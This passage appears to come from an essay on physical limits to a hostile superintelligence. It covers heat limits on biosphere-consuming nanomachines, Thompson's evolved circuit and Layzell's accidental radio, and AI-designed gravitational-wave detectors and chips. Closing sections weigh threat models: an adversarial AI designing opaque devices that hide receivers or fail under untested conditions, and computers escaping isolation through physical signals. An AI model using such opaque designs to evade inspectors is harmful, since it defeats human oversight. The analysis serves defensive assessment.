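If the Earth's surface were 4 °C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more, roughly 500 times as much power as people use. Freitas expects machines of this kind to give off about 100 MJ of heat for each kilogram they build. They could therefore build at most about 10⁸ kilograms a second without warming the surface by more than 4 °C. Living matter has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it at that rate would take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or twenty months. Faster machines would cause more warming,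 which would make them easier to detect.

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute some of Freitas's figures. He assumed that a single radiation hit would disable a machine floating in the air, so he gave these machines heavy shields that slowed their growth. They say this assumption was false and that his figures are neither an upper nor a lower limit. They guess that the fastest possible time to consume all life, starting from a single machine, might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

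The lower end of this range is hard to believe because of the heat calculation, which the criticism of the shields does not affect. By Freitas's formula, machines that gave off 100 MJ per kilogram and finished in thirty days would heat the surface to about the boiling point of water. To finish in three hours without exceeding that temperature, they would have to give off less than about half an MJ per kilogram. Freitas puts the figure for plants and other photosynthesisers at about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. Drexler thinks 0.1 MJ per kilogram may be possible in theory, so known laws do not rule out the three-hour figure, though Freitas knows of no design that comes close.

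The formula assumes that the surface loses heat only by radiating it into space. If the heat from burning every living thing spread evenly through the oceans, it would warm them by only about a hundredth of a degree. Freitas argues that it could not spread in time, because most of it would be released on land, under a layer of still air that conducts heat poorly.

Heat also limits a factory of the kind Drexler proposed. Freitas cites Drexler's calculation that such a system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. At 100 MJ of heat per kilogram of product, a one-kilogram factory working at that speed would give off 100 kilowatts, about as much as forty electric kettles. It would need powerful cooling or much more efficient chemistry, or it would have to work more slowly.

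These limits are reassuring about machines that might cover a continent, but much less so about a single factory. A factory that made a tonne of material a day at 20 MJ per kilogram would need about 230 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket, so inspectors could not find it from its electricity use.

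## Designs found by search: evolved circuits and machine-designed instruments

A search program that tests its designs on real hardware doesn't have to be told which physical effects to include, whereas someone designing a molecular machine by calculation has to choose them in advance. The program tries many designs, scores each one on how well it does a job, and makes new designs from the best. The best design may depend on an effect that nobody considered. In principle, a machine could use an undiscovered physical law this way without first identifying it.

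### A circuit that evolved on a chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, reported the first circuit that artificial evolution had produced directly on a programmable chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the chip, a field-programmable gate array, which is a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can change at any time. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits set each cell's function and which neighbours it sent signals to, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits.

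The circuit had to output 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for another, where the tones were square waves of about 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a capacitor that charges at a known rate. Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to cross a cell, so crossing all 100 cells would take at most half a microsecond, while one cycle of the higher tone lasts 100 microseconds.

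Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone and measured how much the average output differed between the tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by combining strings, favouring those with high scores, and flipping two or three bits at random.

None of the first 50 circuits could do any part of the task. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run took two to three weeks and tested about 250,000 circuits, a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The search worked because the score rewarded small improvements. Earlier attempts that checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold had failed.

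To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many as he could constant without making the circuit worse. This left 32 cells, some of which had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. Holding one of these constant badly disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its output. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

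Thompson later studied the circuit with Paul Layzell and found that it responds to the length of each high-voltage pulse, which is about 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher. The whole circuit settles into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, and they could detect no activity until the pulse ended. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output is correct for the pulse's length, so something on the chip must change slowly during the pulse. Their best guess was a tiny, unintended capacitance that charges or discharges, but they could not confirm it. A computer simulation of the circuit did not work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

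They did explain the unconnected cells, which lie next to signal paths whose delays have to be exactly right.

Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range it had experienced during evolution, centred on about 31 °C. When he heated the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output became unsteady. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another member of the final population did almost perfectly there. After 100 more generations, the population had recovered a perfect score. The circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same type. Thompson proposed to evolve sturdier circuits by testing each candidate on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

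### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Layzell also tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal without an input signal. He wanted it to run at 25,000 cycles a second using ten transistors and no capacitors. The transistors sat on a board of programmable switches, which he called the evolvable motherboard. Oscillation was so unlikely to appear by chance that he also had to reward strong output, even if it was only noise.

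In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Bird and Layzell report that 10 of their 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. In some of the other runs, circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and the signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to pass for oscillation.

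Nobody had supplied the aerial that a radio receiver needs, so the circuits used the copper tracks on the board as one. The tracks were connected to an open switch with such high resistance that even a faint signal could produce a voltage. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate also responded when someone's hand came close.

The real oscillators had hidden dependencies too. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Earlier circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed through it to ground.

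Bird and Layzell found only one earlier device that had developed its own sensors in a comparable way. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution and passed a current through it, which made threads of iron grow between them. Whenever the system did what he wanted, he gave it more current, which let the threads grow further. In about half a day, he trained one dish to distinguish a tone of 50 cycles a second from one of 100. He grew others that responded to magnetism or acidity.

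They argue that no simulation could do this in practice, because programmers have to specify in advance which parts of the environment can affect the device. This is a good reason to treat a search on real hardware differently from a simulated one. It also means that anyone who wants to isolate a computer has to consider physical signals as well as network cables.

### Whether such a search could find a new law

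If an unknown force acted between the parts of a chip, Thompson's search could in principle have used it, just as it used whatever kept time during the pulses. He never identified that effect, so there is no direct proof that known physics explains it. But an undiscovered force is an extremely unlikely explanation. The supply voltage gives each electron at most about 5 eV, far inside the range where physicists have tested the known laws. The limits on fifth forces also allow only an extremely weak one between the parts of a chip.

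A search also needs an effect large enough to change a design's score. Averaging N tests reduces random noise only by a factor of √N, so to select for an effect a million times smaller than the noise in one test, Thompson would have needed about a trillion tests. At five seconds each, that is nearly 160,000 years. A faster machine could run many more tests, but an undiscovered force within the known limits would probably be far more than a million times smaller than the noise.

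A search on hardware is a good way to find effects that people know about in principle but left out of their designs. It could find a new physical law only if the hardware greatly amplified a weak effect, as a particle detector does, or if the search ran at energies that physicists have not explored.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States, detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime from events such as colliding black holes. Each observatory sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

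Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to look for better layouts of lasers and mirrors. Ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts, too many to optimise one by one. So they started with a general grid of mirrors and beam splitters that contains many layouts at once. Making a mirror fully transparent, for example, amounts to removing it. A program could then search for a layout by gradually adjusting up to a few hundred numbers. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor.

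The program was a numerical optimiser without general intelligence, and the only information it had about earlier detectors was in its simulator and limits. The researchers compared its designs with Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, after adjusting more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies, so a design could outperform Voyager only by having a better layout.

| Target | Frequencies (cycles per second) | Largest gain in sensitivity over the adjusted Voyager |
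|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes left by the earliest stars | 10–30 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star collisions | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times |

The average gains are smaller, at 1.6 times for the best supernova design and 4.1 times for the best neutron-star design. But a detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should record about 69 times as many events.

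All these gains come from simulations that left out the heat vibrations of the mirror coatings. When the physicists calculated the noise from these vibrations for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities, the spaces where light bounces between mirrors, so they lengthened the cavities to at least five metres. The general-purpose design would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain.

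The program also exploited the scoring method. The researchers scored each design on its sensitivity at 100 separate frequencies. When they used fewer, the program produced designs that were sensitive only in very narrow bands around those frequencies. Layzell's radios similarly picked up signals that were steady for just long enough to score well. A search optimises the score, so it can produce a design that exploits a mistake in a simulator. Such a design may not work once built, unlike Thompson's circuit, which worked on a real chip.

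### How far people understood the detectors

Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised LIGO in the 2000s, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the AI's first designs looked like "alien things". They had no symmetry, and if a student had brought him one, he would have called it ridiculous. His team removed every part that made little difference, then spent months working out what the rest did.

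One design had an extra ring, three kilometres long, between the main instrument and the light detector. The physicists realised that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari thinks LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive if its builders had known this. That is much less than the gains in the table, which compare simulated designs with a future detector.

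The supernova design passes its signal through a small cavity with mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. The pressure of the light noticeably moves mirrors with so little mass, which amplifies the signal about a thousand times while increasing the noise only slightly. Krenn and colleagues recognised this as a new version of a known effect, the optical spring. They found the neutron-star design the least intuitive, and simplifying it halved its sensitivity. An agent that didn't need to explain its design could have kept the complicated version.

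Thousands of physicists had thought about LIGO for 40 years without finding these layouts, so a program can surprise experts without being more intelligent than they are. But the physicists could have calculated a limit on what any layout would achieve, using a result that Vladimir Braginsky and colleagues published in 2000. The limit follows from the uncertainty principle. The more certain the amount of light energy in the arms, the less precisely that light can reveal a change in their length. Rearranging the mirrors can bring a detector closer to this limit but not past it.

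Experimenters have built some of Krenn's other machine-made designs. Two particles are entangled when measurements on them are linked in a way that no ordinary shared cause could explain. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle two particles of light that had never met. When a program from Krenn's group produced a simpler method, Krenn was convinced it was wrong. A mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led from Nanjing University reported that it worked in an experiment.

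### Radio chips

Engineers have also started to use such searches to design the kinds of hardware that companies sell. In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, with colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, described a way to design chips for high-frequency wireless signals. At these frequencies, the shape of the metal on the chip determines how signals travel, so designers usually choose from a small set of regular shapes and adjust them.

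Sengupta's method instead divides the metal layer into tiny squares, each either filled or empty. A 20-by-20 grid has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹²⁰. Calculating each pattern's behaviour from the equations of electromagnetism would be slow, so the group trained a neural network to predict it. A program can then search for a suitable pattern in minutes, instead of the days or weeks an engineer might need.

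The resulting shapes look random. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand them, although they can work better than conventional designs. He also warned that the method sometimes proposes structures that do not work, so engineers still have to check them. Checking a pattern is much easier than finding it. An engineer can solve the equations for that pattern alone, or make the chip and measure it, without knowing why the shape works.

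### Experiments people cannot follow

Logan Wright, a Yale physicist who has let an AI run his laser experiments, believes that an AI will soon design an experiment people cannot understand, according to The News International. Whether the results would count as science is an open question. HotHardware's *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* reports that Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department, thinks scepticism and critical discussion between people will remain vital as programs take over more of the design.

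People have had mixed success in understanding designs found by search. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, say that it usually takes weeks to understand a machine-designed experiment. They use the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks's definition of understanding, by which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. By this standard, nobody fully understands Thompson's circuit, since even a careful simulation failed to reproduce its behaviour.

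How people set up the search also affects how well they understand the resulting designs. In 2021 Krenn's group began to represent optical experiments as networks of points and lines and to delete every line that was unnecessary for the result. They say that people can usually understand these designs immediately. After solving one problem this way, they saw how to extend the solution to more complicated forms of entanglement without another search. AlphaGalileo's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* describes more recent work that encourages an AI to express what it has learned as rules that researchers can reuse.

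These methods work when the people running the search want to understand the result and can accept some loss of performance. A superintelligence working against people would have no reason to simplify its designs for them. Wright's forecast therefore seems plausible for designs, but it would not imply that they used new physics.

### Rules too complex to state

Noah Smith goes further than Wright's forecast, suggesting that materials may follow useful patterns too complicated for anyone to hold in mind. In Noahpinion he extends the idea to biology and compares people to a dog, which will never understand quantum mechanics. He gives language as an example of such a pattern, because engineers built programs that write fluently even though nobody could write down simple laws that explain how language works.

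Smith's patterns need not be a fourth kind of "unknown physics", alongside new fundamental laws, unpredicted phenomena and unforeseen designs, because a complicated pattern can follow entirely from simple rules. By 2012 researchers at Moscow State University had calculated perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. In some of these positions one side can force a win, but it takes more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters can see no purpose in most of those moves. The results contain many regularities that nobody can put into words, but all of them follow from the simple rules of chess.

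A complex pattern in the behaviour of materials would be a surprise under known law, because the equation for electrons and nuclei already implies it, even if nobody can do the calculation. It would be a separate kind of unknown physics only if the fundamental laws themselves were too complex to state. For ordinary matter, the known laws are short and agree with experiment so closely that they leave almost nothing for a hidden, complicated law to explain.

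Smith's idea still matters to anyone who wants to prepare. People can explain many surprises soon after discovering them. Theorists explained the superconductivity of magnesium diboride within a few years, for example, and could then apply the explanation to other compounds. But if a device relied on a pattern too complex to explain, people would have to rely on testing it, however long they studied it.

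Tests show how a device behaves only under the conditions tried. Thompson's circuit would pass any number of tests at 31 °C and then malfunction on a hot day. Someone who didn't know how it worked might not think of varying the temperature, let alone unplugging a soldering iron across the room. Thompson did not intend these weaknesses, but a hostile designer could build in a response to a condition nobody would think to test.

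Known laws of physics would still limit such a device. An inspector who could not explain how it worked could measure its mass and power supply and calculate the most energy it could release. That limit would help the inspector judge whether the device could be a bomb, but not whether it could do harm by collecting information. Layzell's accidental radios produced signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts, and a limit on their energy would not have given anyone reason to suspect that they were receivers.
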